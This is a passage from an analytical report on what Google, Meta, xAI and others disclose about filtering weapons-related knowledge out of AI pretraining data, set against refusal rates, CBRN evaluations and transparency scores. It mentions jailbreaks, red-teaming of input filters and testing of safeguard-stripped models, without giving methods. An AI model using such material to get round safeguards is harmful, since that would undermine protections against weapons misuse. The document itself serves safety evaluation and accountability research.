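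The Gemini 2.5 cards are vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentions deduplication, quality filtering, and "safety filtering in line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly". Google used nearly the same wording in the cards for *Gemini 2.5 Flash* and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think*. The wording gives a motive for filtering but no rule for what to remove, so almost any filter would fit it.

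Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a model card for it. The card that followed was six pages long, according to Fortune, and at least one AI governance expert called its safety information "meager". Google promised a more detailed technical report. By 9 May 2025 the card had grown to 17 pages, mostly about tests for dangerous capabilities, with a single sentence on how Google filtered its training data.

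The promised report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says that Google applies safety filtering to its pretraining data "for our strictest policies". This makes clear that the filter runs before pretraining, but it sounds narrower than the Gemini 1.0 wording, which didn't limit the filter to some of the policies. The report also mentions new filtering methods since Gemini 1.5, but Google presents those as improvements in data quality.

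Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the fullest description of data filtering. It repeats the sentence from the 2.5 cards and adds that Google honors robots.txt, a file that site owners use to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Google also says it filters irrelevant or harmful content "on a case-by-case basis", including content that is "pornographic, violent, or violative of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) laws".

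The word "including" allows for other targets, and "violent" might cover weapons, though a recipe for a nerve agent needn't describe any violence. Gemini also learns from images and video, where "pornographic" and "violent" are natural labels, so Google may have had images and video in mind more than text. "Case-by-case" could mean that Google decides separately for each dataset or for each document. If it decides by dataset, it might not apply a given filter to some datasets at all.

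The longer passage may just be a fuller description of the same filter, so it isn't good evidence of a new one. Google says the card contains more information than its earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro also has the same January 2025 knowledge cutoff as Gemini 2.5, so the two models' training data probably overlap a great deal.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which follows the European Union's standard form, repeats the three categories but says that data processing "may" involve this filtering, where the model card says it "involves" it. Google gives the same answer to the form's question about how it removes illegal content, and it left the optional field for other information about data processing blank.

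| Document | Date | What Google says about safety filtering | Content it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 report | December 2023, later revised | Removes harmful content "based on our policies" | "High-risk content", such as dangerous images |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview card | May 2025 | In line with Google's commitment to safety | None |
| Gemini 2.5 report | July 2025 | Applies to "our strictest policies" | None |
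| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card | August 2025 | Same as the 2.5 Pro Preview card | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro card | November 2025 | Filters harmful content case by case | Pornographic, violent, CSAM |
| EU summary | July 2026 | "May" filter harmful content | Pornographic, violent, CSAM |

Google gives no amount and no measured effect in any of these statements.

The cards for *Gemini 3 Flash* (December 2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the training data. According to the EU summary, which lists models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), every later model in the Gemini 3 family builds on Gemini 3 Pro. These models therefore start with whatever filtering Gemini 3 Pro had.

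Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, is not on that list. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has a separate entry for it, updated on 13 October 2026. Unless Google built Argon on Gemini 3 Pro, it had to decide again what to remove from the pretraining data, and its statements about Gemini 3 Pro don't show what it decided for Argon.

### Do the policies cover weapons?

Google ties its filtering to its content policies, so those policies are the closest thing to a filter criterion it has published. In the Gemini 1.0 report, Google lists child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, malicious content, and "dangerous content such as guidance on how to make weapons". A filter that enforced all of these would remove instructions for making any weapon, conventional or biological.

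By 2025 Google had changed the list. The Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro documents give six kinds of content that Gemini should not produce:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or "instructing in activities that could cause real-world harm"
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

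The weapons example no longer appears, but instructions for a biological weapon plainly belong under dangerous content, so Google does treat weapons instructions as harmful. Google leaves unclear whether the pretraining filter enforces that policy or only some of the others.

Google wrote these policies for the model's answers, and they are hard to apply to documents. If the filter followed the dangerous-content policy literally, it would remove many virology papers, a fair amount of chemistry, and most books on demolition. Google presumably applies a narrower rule, but it doesn't describe it.

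Google also doesn't say which policies it means by "our strictest policies". Child safety is almost certainly one of them, because Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro had to meet launch thresholds developed by child-safety experts. In the same card, it mentions testing for issues "outside of our strict policies", which confirms that it treats some policies as stricter than others but doesn't identify them. If the strictest ones correspond to the content that Google names in its data section, dangerous content may not qualify. They don't match exactly, though, since "violent" isn't one of the six policies.

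The Gemini 3 Pro card cites Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which forbids customers from using the model in dangerous and illicit ways. The policy does not cover training data.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Pro model cards both list "conditional pre-training" alongside "dataset filtering" among Google's safeguards. The term usually means labeling undesirable text and leaving it in the data. The model learns to associate the label with that text, so the developer can later steer it toward the unlabeled kind. Google doesn't explain its version. If Google handled weapons text this way, the model would be less likely to produce it but would still have learned it.

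Google uses "safety filtering" to mean removing child sexual abuse material and, in at least some cases, pornography and violence. For Gemini 1.0, the stated scope probably also included weapons instructions. For Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro, it is unclear from the wording whether Google filtered out weapons-related data.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in three accounts

Google describes its safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general part of the model card, in the technical report, and in its frontier safety results. Those results come from tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's procedure for handling catastrophic risks. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give Google time to prepare. Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro results in the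 model card, and the Gemini 3 Pro results in both the model card and a separate report.

| Account of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Where filtering appears | What Google says about it |
|---|---|---|
| General part of the card | Data section, and first in a list of six safeguards | It reflects Google's commitment to safety |
| Technical report | List of training safeguards | It applies to pretraining data, for the strictest policies |
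| Frontier safety results in the card | Nowhere | Google's one example of a safeguard is refusing dangerous prompts |

The three accounts don't contradict each other, but Google doesn't mention filtering where it discusses CBRN. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4.5 cards, by contrast, leave weapons out of the data section and list the filtering of weapons-related data among the safeguards against catastrophic risk. Where Google mentions filtering suggests that it sees filtering as part of ordinary content safety. That would fit the categories it named later, and it makes a dedicated CBRN filter somewhat less likely.

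In a test described in the technical report, Google had other Gemini models attack each model with prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro broke the dangerous-content policy 43.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3%. This drop does not isolate the effect of filtering, because Google changed the training data, the refusal training and much else between the two models. The test also measures what a model is willing to write, so a model could improve on it without losing any knowledge.

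### Google's findings on CBRN

Whatever Google filtered, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a good deal of relevant knowledge. In the May 2025 card, Google DeepMind reports that the model generated detailed technical knowledge in biological, radiological and nuclear domains. It potentially lowered barriers at several stages for people with few resources. Google concluded that it fell short of the critical level because it didn't consistently or completely get them past the main bottlenecks. (Google left open-ended questions on chemistry to outside testers.)

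Google also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice tests, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, and it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on all of them. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs so the model couldn't gain from a habit of choosing the first option, for example. Shuffling doesn't stop a model from choosing the longest option, which O'Brien and colleagues found to be a surprisingly good strategy on WMDP. The results make a broad biology filter unlikely, but they don't rule out a narrow one, for the same reason that OpenAI's WMDP scores don't.

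In the same card, Google warns that revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model that reaches a critical level for cyberattacks, not CBRN. Google planned to test models more often and speed up work on safeguards. It doesn't list pretraining filtering in the plan, which is unsurprising because a filter can't help a model that has already finished pretraining, and one aimed at hacking would remove code that Google wants. Google had deliberately increased the amount and variety of code in Gemini 2.5's pretraining data.

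Google expected that no model developed before its next regular tests would reach the critical level for CBRN. But Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for harder reasoning and released in August 2025, crossed the CBRN alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, and later concluded that it hadn't. The Deep Think model card contains the same general sentence about safety filtering as the cards for models that hadn't crossed the alert threshold.

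Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the CBRN alert threshold, but this doesn't show that Google removed knowledge from it. Google had changed the framework in September 2025. The old critical level covered significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers help that would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which Google considers closer to real-world risk. In the tests, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on laboratory biology questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second lowest of four grades.

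Google DeepMind adds that it continues to deploy CBRN safeguards as a precaution. It doesn't specify them in that passage, so it's unclear whether they include filtering pretraining data.

How Google judges risk may help explain why filtering gets so little attention. Its experts compare Gemini's answers with what someone could find on the web. In the nuclear tests, Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate and actionable, but Google was reassured because they contained little new information. By that standard, removing public documents from the training data achieves little, since an attacker could read them anyway.

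That reasoning holds for single facts but is weaker for everything else. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro provided some extra help by combining procedures scattered across different sources. A model needs the pieces before it can combine them, so filtering enough of them out of the pretraining data could reduce this help even if each piece stayed on the web.

### Google DeepMind's research position

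Google DeepMind has written much more plainly about filtering dangerous knowledge as a research problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) sets out how a developer could prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It discusses filtering under "capability suppression", meaning methods that leave a model unable to answer certain requests. The discussion covers what developers could do and does not claim that Google had filtered weapons data out of any Gemini model.

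By the paper's standard, suppressing an ability succeeds completely only if restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Refusal training falls well short of this, and the paper cites evidence that it mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls filtering the "most intuitive intervention" but says it requires the developer to classify every piece of training data, which is "expensive and will likely be somewhat inaccurate".

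The objection that filtering takes too much computation looks weaker than it did, because four months later O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data using less than 1% of the computation that training took. Google would need to filter far more text, but it also uses far more computation for training.

The objection about accuracy has held up better. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier did not improve their filter when they tried it on real data. But they also argue that partial suppression can be useful, particularly for closed models, whose weights attackers don't have. If so, an inaccurate filter may still be worth having.

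One alternative in the paper is gradient routing, which tries to tolerate labeling mistakes. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer labels the harmful documents it can find and leaves them in the training data.
2. During training, it steers what the model learns from those documents into one part of the network.
3. That part becomes good at predicting harmful text, so it also tends to absorb what the model learns from harmful documents that nobody labeled.
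4. After training, the developer deletes that part.

Gradient routing could therefore remove some of the knowledge that an ordinary filter misses, provided the labels aren't too unreliable. It outperformed filtering in simple experiments with imperfect labels. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether the method would seriously damage a model's general abilities.

The paper also discusses unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Researchers disagree about whether current methods remove the knowledge or only make it harder to access. According to the paper, these methods could still be useful for a closed model, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

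The later *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, is somewhat more favorable to filtering for weapons in particular. It calls removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data promising, though developers can't easily be sure of finding all of it in such large datasets. It cites early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as assisting with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Google's published examples of filtered content are closer to the simple kind. Google has good reasons to remove that content anyway, since some of it is illegal and few customers want the rest, but filtering out weapons knowledge may accomplish more.

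## Meta, xAI, Amazon and other closed developers

In April 2026 Meta credited pretraining data filtering with helping its new model, Muse Spark, refuse requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI, the developer of Grok, has said it filters training data for "quality and safety", without mentioning weapons. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere also offer closed models, but Meta's and xAI's statements are not evidence of what those companies remove.

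### Meta credits its filter with refusals

Meta is known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, but its Muse Spark model is closed. People use it through the Meta AI app and website, and at launch only selected users had API access. Meta reports in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the model strongly resists requests about chemical and biological weapons, and describes its refusals as "enabled by pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". System-level guardrails are checks around the model in the finished product, such as deployment classifiers.

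Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on the same day as the launch post, says the company builds in protections at every stage, "from filtering the data the model learns from" to guardrails in the product. This statement is weaker than the one in the launch post because it doesn't connect the filtering with weapons, and it seems to describe Meta's general practice rather than something Meta did for one named model. The post also covers child safety, crime and ideological balance, so the filtering could concern any of these.

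Even the launch post leaves some doubt about what Meta removed. Meta credits its filter with better refusals on weapons but doesn't say that the filter targeted weapons-related text. It most likely did remove some, since it would be strange to credit a filter for something unrelated, such as pornography, with better behavior on nerve agents. Meta gives no method, criterion or amount. The filter was probably narrow, because Meta had more than 1,000 physicians help curate training data for health questions and is unlikely to have done that while removing most virology and toxicology from the corpus.

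The claim is also odd because refusing is a behavior, and a filter changes a model's knowledge. A model trained on no text about nerve agents can still try to answer a question about them and get the chemistry wrong.

A filter might raise the refusal rate indirectly. A model trained on fewer texts in which someone asks for a weapon recipe and gets one might be less likely to supply one. A grader might also count a vague answer as a refusal when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Or the filter might make the model worse at telling dangerous questions from ordinary ones, as Rathi and Radford found when they trained small models to refuse after filtering whole documents. That would raise the refusal rate for a bad reason. Meta may only have meant that its three safeguards together make the product safer, which is plausible but is little evidence of what the filter does on its own.

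### Why a refusal rate can't measure a filter

Take an invented model that could usefully answer 800 of 1,000 questions about weapons if it had no safeguards. The developer filters the pretraining data, then adds refusal training and guardrails, and the finished product refuses 980 of the questions. The filter may have achieved nothing, or it may have removed three quarters of the relevant knowledge:

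| | Filter had no effect | Filter removed three quarters of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 980 | 980 |
| Questions answered | 20 | 20 |
| Useful answers among those 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Useful answers if a jailbreak stopped every refusal | 800 | 200 |

The refusal rate is 98% whether the filter is worthless or very good, so it doesn't measure how well the filter works. The filter affects only the answers that get through, a difference of 12 answers while the other safeguards work and 600 once they fail.

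Overlap between safeguards makes it even harder to tell how much each one contributes. Refusal training and guardrails would each stop many of the same questions. If a developer switches off the guardrails and the refusal rate barely changes, the guardrails look useless, but refusal training might look just as useless if it were removed instead. The developer has to test versions of the system with different safeguards missing to find out what each one adds.

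This is easy for guardrails and takes fairly little compute for refusal training, since both come after pretraining. For a filter, the developer would have to pretrain a second model on unfiltered data, as Chen and colleagues did for their pairs of models, and then compare what the two models know, preferably before training either to refuse.

### The versions that Meta tested

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, gives results for three versions of the company's system. The "helpful-only" version has not had the safety training that teaches a model to refuse.

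| Version | Pretraining | Safety training | Product guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only Muse Spark | Apparently the same | No | No |
| Muse Spark | Apparently the same | Yes | No |
| Meta AI | Apparently the same | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of safety training, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the guardrails. No pair shows the effect of the filter, as nothing in Meta's description suggests that it repeated pretraining on unfiltered data.

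Meta reports results for two of its cybersecurity safeguards separately. Testers who tried to trick the system into helping with cyberattacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark and 8.2% against Meta AI, so Meta AI's guardrails made little difference.

For biology and chemistry, however, Meta ran its refusal tests on the deployed product. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and research that people could misuse, and 99.4% of those in Meta's own set on chemical weapons. If the claim in the launch post is based on these results, it reflects the combined effect of all three safeguards.

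The comparison with competitors doesn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% of the BioTIER prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 60%. Meta accessed both models through their APIs, so the results exclude any extra guardrails that Anthropic and Google use in their own apps. A model can also refuse more often just because its developer has a stricter policy on dual-use questions.

Two results together suggest that Meta AI's refusals come mostly from the later safeguards. The Human Pathogens Capabilities Test has 100 questions about practical work with dangerous pathogens. Its developers marked 87 that a model should refuse, and Meta AI refused 94.3% of those. Yet Muse Spark scored 55.7% on the test. Even if it answered all 13 unmarked questions correctly, it must have got more than 40 of the marked ones right.

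That calculation is approximate, because Meta leaves refused questions out of its scores and measured refusals with a different question format. But most of what the product refuses to discuss in this test seems to be material that the model handles about as well as the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model refuses because filtering left it without the knowledge to answer.

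### The "unmitigated" model already had the filter

Meta rates each new frontier model before and after it applies mitigations. It rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before mitigations, meaning Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. With mitigations, the rating fell to "moderate or lower".

For the tests closest to real attacks, the "before" model was the helpful-only version, which Meta says measures the model's capabilities "without model-level safety interventions". That isn't quite right if Meta filtered the pretraining data, because leaving out refusal training and switching off a classifier doesn't restore the documents the filter removed. In that case, the model Meta rated "high risk" already had whatever benefit the filter provided, and the filter alone wasn't enough to bring it below the threshold.

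Meta based the rating partly on 44 tasks that it developed with outside specialists and the AI company Faculty. The tasks cover steps that usually stop attackers, such as making, purifying or releasing an agent, along with planning and operational security. The model had no web search or other tools, so it had to rely on what it had learned. Specialists wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the points on average.

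| Tasks | Number | Muse Spark, helpful-only | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Operational execution | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The last two columns give the number of tasks on which each model was at least possibly enabling.

These tasks are a better test of a narrow filter than WMDP, because they cover the dangerous details that WMDP leaves out. Whatever Meta removed, Muse Spark could still answer from memory well enough to earn at least half the points on most of the chemical tasks.

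This doesn't prove that the filter failed, because an unfiltered Muse Spark might have done even better. The grading was also rough, since another AI model did the scoring and Meta left "critical failures" out of the reported results because specialists disagreed about how to define them. A fluent answer could therefore count as enabling even if it contained a mistake that would ruin the attempt. The open-weight model doesn't work as an unfiltered control either, because Meta doesn't name it and it would differ from Muse Spark in many other ways.

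Meta's helpful-only model still refused often enough that the testers had to use a jailbreak. Meta attributes the refusals to "residual safety data that cannot be fully removed". Some refusals may have entered the training data before safety training began, either because Meta added them or because the web now contains so many chatbot conversations. If so, early training data can affect refusals through what it includes as well as what a filter removes.

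### What Meta lists as mitigations

In the report's section on chemical and biological mitigations, Meta describes refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, ways to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behavior over time. It doesn't mention the pretraining filter there. Meta says it has left out some safeguards because describing them would weaken them.

The staff who wrote this section probably left out the filter because they thought of mitigations as things a company adds to a finished model. OpenAI and Anthropic also emphasize such safeguards in their arguments for release. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, since Meta had already announced the filter in the launch post.

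Meta has promised to disclose more than this. According to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its preparedness reports will describe the mitigations it implements, how it chose them, and how it decided they were adequate. Meta will also explain any redactions as far as it can without creating undue risk. If the filter is one reason Muse Spark behaves safely on weapons, as the launch post claims, this promise should cover the filter. Meta could keep the promise without publishing a list of dangerous topics, for example by reporting the share of documents it removed and the difference between two small models trained with and without the filter.

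Meta also did not test against attackers who fine-tune the model, because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for a closed product, but it excludes weight theft. The tests therefore did not measure resistance to fine-tuning, which is the main advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering.

Meta says it evaluated its new pretraining recipe by training a series of small models and measuring how much computation each needed to reach a given level of performance. It found that the recipe needed less than a tenth of the computation used for Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model. Meta could also have tested its weapons filter by training some of those small models with and without it, which would have added only modestly to the work.

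A comparison with Llama 4 Maverick can't show how the change in data selection affected the model's behavior, because Meta also changed the architecture and optimization method and introduced a new approach to safety training.

### Muse Spark's successors

Meta has since released two models based on Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the first, which has several copies of the model work on a problem together when someone uses it. This doesn't change the pretraining data. The second, Muse Spark 1.1, was released in July 2026. Meta says it built this model on the original Muse Spark, now called 1.0, so its pretraining data presumably went through the same filter.

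The July release, Muse Spark 1.1, was riskier in one respect because Meta opened it to outside developers, who can write their own instructions for the model and connect it to other software. Meta says in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it adapted its chemical and biological mitigations to this setting and added new ones.

Meta again tested three versions: a helpful-only one, the model without guardrails, and the full system. Meta doesn't describe any of them as trained on unfiltered data. The full system refused 97.7% of the BioTIER prompts, almost the same share as before.

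Muse Spark 1.1 did somewhat better than the earlier model on several biology tests, including the pathogens test, where the score rose from 55.7% to 61.9%. If both models share one filter, the rise must come from something else, such as additional training or a difference in testing. Meta used the helpful-only version for all of the 1.1 results but only for some of the earlier ones, so part of the gain may come from that difference. Even after filtering pretraining data, a developer can't assume that a model's dangerous abilities will stay the same with further training.

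### xAI filters for "quality and safety"

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains one sentence on filtering training data. The company says it uses procedures "such as de-duplication and classification" to ensure the data's "quality and safety prior to training". Removing duplicates serves quality, while classification could serve either purpose. xAI doesn't say what its classifiers look for.

Anthropic names the same two methods in its 2026 cards, but xAI also says that it filters for safety, and xAI is clearer about timing. Its phrase "prior to training" rules out a filter that began partway through training, which Rathi and Radford found to be much less effective.

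| Question | Meta's launch post for Muse Spark | xAI's card for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name weapons-related content? | Yes, but as the subject of refusals | No |
| Does it name the method? | No | Only "classification" |
| Does it give the filter criterion? | No | No |
| Does it say how much the company removed? | No | No |
| Does it report a measured effect? | No, it credits three safeguards with one result | No |
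| Does it apply to the released model? | Yes | Yes |

xAI had good reason to be specific about biology. Elsewhere in the card, it calls Grok 4's expert-level biology capabilities its "area of highest concern" and reports that the model beat human experts at finding problems in laboratory protocols and virology experiments. It also gives the model high scores on WMDP, including 87% on biology through the programming interface. xAI says it removed its safeguards for these tests. As with Meta's helpful-only model, it can't have removed a pretraining filter, so the scores show what Grok 4 knew after any filtering of its data.

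### xAI's other filters

In response to Grok 4's knowledge of biology, xAI deployed "narrow, topically-focused filters", and it did the same for chemical weapons. These are input filters, which reject forbidden requests from users and do not remove anything from the pretraining data.

xAI gives a criterion for them that it doesn't give for its data filter. They look for detailed information or substantial help with the critical steps toward a weapon, which xAI lists in its risk management framework. The company could have used the same list to search its training data, although it would have needed to decide what to do with a paper that describes one of those steps for a legitimate reason.

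Later cards contain more wording that could be mistaken for a description of pretraining data filtering. When xAI writes in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that "we train our filters with a mix of synthetic and production data", it is referring to its input filters, which reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, among other things. xAI had Grok attack these filters to make them harder to get around.

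xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the input filter refused "almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". This result covers only direct requests, an important limit because an attacker can disguise a request. The company says it wants to make the filter more robust and is considering other measures, such as real-time monitoring. If the model lacked the knowledge, a disguised request that got past the filter would reveal less.

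xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains another list that looks like a possible filter criterion. xAI tests whether its models refuse to help with serious crimes, including "creating or planning chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons". This covers all four parts of CBRN, but it describes what a user is trying to do. A document in a training corpus has no user, so the category says little about which documents a developer should remove.

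xAI's statement about filtering Grok 4's data doesn't automatically apply to its later models. The company, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, gave some of them extra training. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* both mention anonymized data from Cursor, a programming tool. That data is unlikely to contain much about weapons. Still, a statement about one model's corpus doesn't cover text that the developer adds for the next one.

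### Nuclear secrets as a filter

xAI comes closest to discussing weapons data in training when it explains why it didn't test Grok 4 on radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI argues that government bodies such as the US Department of Energy restrict the relevant information. Models are therefore less likely to train on it and less likely to give it to users. xAI adds that nuclear material is hard to obtain and that Grok's instructions tell it to refuse such requests.

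In xAI's account, government secrecy keeps sensitive information out of the pretraining data, as a filter would. But xAI doesn't say that it checked the corpus for leaked or declassified documents, and without testing the model's nuclear knowledge, it has no direct evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both subjects and found that it had detailed technical knowledge of them.

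The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones. A nuclear bomb depends on designs that governments guard closely. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and much of what is known about radioactive sources appears in ordinary medical and industrial literature.

In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025), xAI acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It warned that they could "help automate knowledge compilation", which would let someone get past obstacles faster. Secrecy offers limited protection against this, because a model might combine individually public facts into something dangerous.

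In its reasoning about nuclear weapons, xAI believes that a model is less likely to reveal information that was never in its training data. If this is right, it is also a reason to filter biology data. Governments keep some nuclear information out of the corpus, but they restrict much less of biology, so a developer that wanted the same protection for biology would have to remove the documents itself. In the Grok 4 card, xAI relies on input filters for biology and doesn't say whether it removed any biological weapons data.

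## Checks from outside and from the cards' own test scores

In December 2025 a team of university researchers scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon on how fully each had described the processing of its training data. Together, the six companies earned 2 of 18 possible points. The scores measure only disclosure, so a company that discloses nothing may still have an excellent filter. Outsiders have to rely on a few well-informed people and on the finished models' test results to learn what the companies actually do.

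### Two points out of eighteen

The scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly review of what AI companies publish about their main models. The latest edition rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies are most opaque about their training data and computing power. Some of the fall may reflect stricter scoring, since the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to meet.

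Three of the indicators concern data processing, which the team defines as any method that substantively changes the content of the data. To earn all three points, a company must list every method it uses and, for each one, give the main purpose and explain how it carries it out.

| Company | Model scored | Methods | Purposes | Techniques | Why it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No substantive account of the processing |
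| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vague list of methods, the rest withheld as proprietary |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | List of methods may be incomplete, techniques unexplained |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No information |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No information |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 | 0 | 0 | Purposes only partly explained, techniques too thin |

The answers in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* are sentences from the data section of the o3 card. They cover rigorous filtering, personal information and the Moderation API, but not the CBRN filter that OpenAI lists among its safeguards later in the same card. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon submitted their own reports, while the index team prepared those for Anthropic and xAI. Whoever filled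 in OpenAI's form presumably looked in the section called "Model Data and Training", as most readers would. Mentioning the CBRN filter probably wouldn't have earned the point for methods, because that requires a complete list.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the general sentence on "deduplication and classification", so Anthropic was already using that sentence for Claude 4 in May 2025. The reviewers objected to "including", which leaves the list open, and to "cleaning" and "filtering", which could each cover many steps. Anthropic said it withheld both its purposes and its techniques because the information is proprietary and keeping it private protects the company's competitive position. It didn't argue that describing its filtering would help someone build a weapon.

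Google earned its point by saying that it filters for quality, performance and adherence to its policies. It received a zero for its answer on how it processes data, which appears in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. In that answer, Google quoted its statement about safety filtering for "our strictest policies" and followed it immediately with its six content policies, including the one on dangerous content. This is slight evidence that Google's filter enforces the dangerous-content policy, in which case it might remove some weapons instructions. But Google may only have copied neighboring passages from its technical report without meaning that the filter enforces all six policies.

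Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* contains the first information here about Amazon's data. The company says it uses filtering, deduplication and enrichment, which means adding or changing the labels attached to data. Its example of filtering is the removal of some personal data. When describing its techniques, Amazon named the cloud services it used but did not explain the methods.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *xAI Transparency Report* contain no information on data processing. Their scores of zero apply to Llama 4 and Grok 3, not to what Meta later wrote about Muse Spark or what xAI later wrote about Grok 4.

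Small differences between these scores mean little. Amazon got a point for naming three broad methods, while Anthropic, which named two and used the word "including", got none. Neither company said what its filter looks for.

### What the index doesn't ask

None of the three indicators covers weapons, the amount of data a filter removed, or the filter's effect on the model. The team's example of a full answer on methods lists six steps, from stripping web formatting to removing CSAM images, and none targets weapons data. A company could therefore earn all three points without a weapons filter. It could also publish a detailed account of a weapons filter and still get zero for methods because it left out some routine cleaning.

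Under another indicator, a company earns a point if it names at least one independent organization with direct access to its training data. Such an organization could search the data for weapons protocols and report whether the filter had missed any. Amazon says no third party has this access, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI name none. Google cites security, arguing that detailed information about a dataset makes it easier to poison (to plant harmful material in it). That is a reasonable argument against publishing the data, but a weaker one against showing it to a single auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A company can still earn the point if it justifies keeping narrow parts of the data closed.

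The index still helps in judging how much weight to give a company's silence. These companies leave out most of what they do to their data, so not mentioning a weapons filter is only weak evidence that a company doesn't use one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 and are now last and second-to-last of the six companies that the index has scored every year.

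### Reviews published in 2026

The December 2025 edition still seems to be the latest. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a mid-October article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, treats it as current.

Other reviewers have focused on the training-data summaries that the European Union requires. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. It assessed five existing summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. OpenAI and Google have since published summaries.

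In July the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the summary Meta published for its closed model. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The section on data processing scored 58% for completeness and zero for clarity. These grades measure how well Meta filled in the EU form, and a summary could get a perfect score without mentioning a weapons filter.

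Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that requiring companies to disclose their training data can't make them accountable while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. A developer that filters out weapons-related data, for example, could publish an accurate and complete summary of its data sources without disclosing the definition of harm it used to decide which virology papers to keep.

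### What informed people say about actual practice

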